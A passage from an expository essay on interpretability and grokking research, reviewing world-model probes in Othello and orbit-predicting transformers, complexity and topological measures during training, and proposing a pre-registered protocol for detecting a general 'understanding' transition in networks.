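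Their method is easiest to see in a small case. Take a network that adds mod 7, give each of the seven possible sums a random label of 0 or 1, and train the network on a few labelled pairs. If it learns that 5 + 4 has the label 1, it should also give that label to 1 + 1, because both sums equal 2. Vafa and colleagues measured two things:

- How often a network gives the same label to inputs that are in the same state. The ideal is 100%.
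- How often it gives different labels to inputs in different states. With random labels, an ideal learner does this about half the time.

Both are necessary, because a network that always answers 1 scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. A network that guesses scores 50% on each.

In Othello, networks tended to treat two positions alike when they had the same legal next moves, even if the boards differed. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' intervention. A network may need the board to work out the legal moves but reuse the list of moves more easily, since that list is what its original training rewarded.

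Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it accurately predicted the paths of planets in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small number of gravitational forces. It predicted the remaining forces poorly, and a formula fitted to its predictions did not resemble Newton's law. The formula also changed depending on which part of the data they used. They concluded that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of one compact model.

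Kepler could predict orbits without knowing their cause, but he would have failed a test on Newtonian forces. Similarly, a network can fail a test for one model of the world because it uses a different one, so the result depends on which model the researchers look for.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn which symbols were neighbours. The best linear probe for position explained 86% of the variance. If all intervals count equally, this leaves a typical error of about 11 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which is too large to locate the Earth's orbit. But the network might have stored positions in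 a form that a linear probe misses, as Othello-GPT did with colours.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues gave transformers continuous coordinates instead and added small errors to the training data to make the predictions more stable. These transformers learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When the researchers also restricted them to the most recent positions, they learned representations of force. Newton's law needs only two positions:

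next position ≈ 2·(current) − (previous) + Δt²·(acceleration towards the Sun).

Suppose a planet moves in a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. The planet is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step earlier. The formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987) for its next position, and the true position is (0.9801, 0.1987). A network that sees many past positions can fit an ellipse to them, so training puts little pressure on it to learn this formula.

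Both kinds of transformer predict orbits well, so a test of prediction alone would miss the difference in kind between them. But this difference came from a design decision about how long a history to give each transformer. Comparing short and long histories gives no evidence that a network would move from ellipses to forces by itself after enough training, as we might expect if one last change always led to deeper understanding.

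### Complexity and shape during training

The tests so far compare finished networks or particular snapshots. To detect a transition, we need a measure we can calculate throughout training, preferably without knowing in advance which mechanism will form. Description length is a good candidate because a general rule should take less information to describe than a list of memorized answers.

In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues estimated the complexity of the weights in a 48-layer transformer that learned arithmetic mod 97. They sorted the weights in each layer into four equal groups by size, so that the estimate wouldn't fall just because all the weights shrank. They then divided the weights into 4 × 4 blocks and estimated the length of the shortest program that could produce each block. A block that occurs 1,000 times adds its own complexity only once,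 plus log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits for the repetitions.

The estimate stayed high from step 100 to 1,000, while the network memorized, then fell steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. By step 100,000, skipping the attention heads in layers 16–31 had almost no effect on accuracy. Zhang, Shen and colleagues conclude that generalization isn't acquired gradually. But they report that the network's complexity was already falling while training and test accuracy were constant, which suggests some of the change was gradual.

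As with the stenographer's abbreviations, a fall in complexity doesn't by itself show understanding. Complexity can also rise while a network learns something worthwhile, as it did between the two sudden changes in BERT's grammar. So the measure is most useful alongside tests of what the network can do.

Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, measured shape instead. They treated each number's internal representation as a point, connected points within a certain distance of each other, and gradually increased that distance. If the points form a ring, a loop appears once neighbours connect and disappears when connections across the middle fill it in. For the 12 hours on a clock face of radius 1, the loop appears at a distance of 0.52 and disappears at 1.73, so it persists over a range of 1.21. Loops in a random scatter of points usually disappear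 soon after they form.

In transformers trained to add modulo 197, the longest persistence stayed near 0.08 during memorization and rose to 0.20–0.25 as they generalized. When Tang and colleagues shuffled up to 10% of the training answers, the transformers still generalized and the loop still formed. When they shuffled 20% or more, the transformers memorized but did not generalize within the 60,000 training steps, and the link between loops and test accuracy largely disappeared. This is good evidence that the loop reflects generalization and not just long training.

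The loop is a poor early sign of generalization, though. In the transformers, changes in shape came about 1,000 steps after changes in accuracy, while restricted and excluded loss had revealed the general method before accuracy rose. Perhaps the loop stays hidden until weight decay removes leftover memorization. Tang and colleagues found no such lag in simpler networks without attention.

The measure also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, persistence rose slowly and no dominant loop appeared, as we would expect for a task without a circular structure. A flat curve could mean that a network hasn't changed or that its new method has a different shape. To use such a measure for language, we would first have to know what shape understanding should take.

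### What each view predicts

The table gives the main predictions. The sceptical view covers several arguments, so its column names the relevant one where they differ.

| Test | Threshold view | Graded view | Sceptical view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions outside the training range | Success arrives in all subjects together | Success arrives subject by subject | Success is possible without understanding |
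| Consistency across variants | Odd failures stop together | Some kinds of failure outlast others | Perfect consistency would not satisfy Searle |
| Explaining and applying concepts | The gap closes for all concepts at once | The gap closes concept by concept | Bender and Koller expect a text-only model to fail eventually |
| Proofs of open problems | Similar originality appears in other subjects | A model may excel in mathematics alone | Symbol manipulation is enough to produce a proof |
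| Probes and interventions | Many tasks start to use one new mechanism | Rules and heuristics coexist | Block would count the right mechanism in a system's favour, but Searle would not |
| Adapting to a new task | The network reuses one general model | The network reuses some models and not others | A network limited to correlations should fail on new causal questions |
| Complexity and shape during training | One late, general reorganization | Many changes of different sizes | No pattern would amount to understanding |

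No single row settles the dispute between the threshold and graded views, because the answer depends on whether many unrelated subjects change at the same time and for the same reason.

### A protocol for detecting a final transition

An experiment on this question would produce many curves, and anyone looking for a jump would probably find one. Researchers should therefore publish their measures and decision rule before training begins. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), a study of whether expressions of doubt survive when a language model compresses its memory, provides an example. Its main result depended on 50 test claims the researchers wrote after their first ten showed no effect. They then wrote 60 more and published them with a prediction and a decision rule before running the test.

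The numbers below are illustrative, but a real experiment would need figures just as definite:

1. Choose 40 tasks that share as little structure as possible, such as modular addition, rearrangements, Othello, orbits, grammar in an invented language and stories about mistaken beliefs. For each, write variants and questions outside the training range.
2. Vary the amount of data for each task at random over a sixteenfold range, so that tasks learned separately would improve at different times.
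3. Train networks of four sizes, from 100 million to 6.4 billion weights, with five random starts each. Save a snapshot after every 0.5% of training. Keep the learning rate constant, because lowering it can improve many tasks at once without any change of method.
4. Score each answer by the probability the network gives to the right response, which avoids jumps caused by pass/fail marking. For each task, record when the score on new questions is halfway between its early and final levels.
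5. Use separate pilot runs to develop a procedure for finding components that many tasks share. Fix the procedure, then apply it to the main runs and remove those components. As a comparison, remove the same number of components at random.
6. After any general change, continue training for as long again and look for further changes of method.

Researchers could conclude that a general transition has occurred if, in most runs at some size, at least 32 of the 40 halfway points fall within the same 5% of training. The timing of these points should depend little on the amount of data for each task, and removing the shared components should return most of those tasks to their earlier scores. If the halfway points were spread independently and evenly, about two would fall in any given 5% of training, and the chance of finding even 20 in the same 5% would be far less than one in a billion. To call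 the change a phase transition, researchers would also have to show that it keeps narrowing as the system grows, as in finite-size scaling.

No evidence can fully confirm that the general change is final, because another change might come later. The claim is false if three or more tasks later improve abruptly and removing newly formed components undoes the improvement.

The threshold view also needs a result that would count against it, because its defenders could otherwise always say that the networks were too small. They should state in advance what a network past the threshold can do, for example that it answers 95% of new questions correctly on at least 30 tasks, including questions outside the training range, and stays consistent across variants. The view would be wrong about networks that reach this level without a final transition. That would be the case if no 5% stretch of training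 contained even half of the tasks' halfway points, and the timing of each task depended on its own supply of data. If no network reached the agreed level, the experiment would leave the question open.
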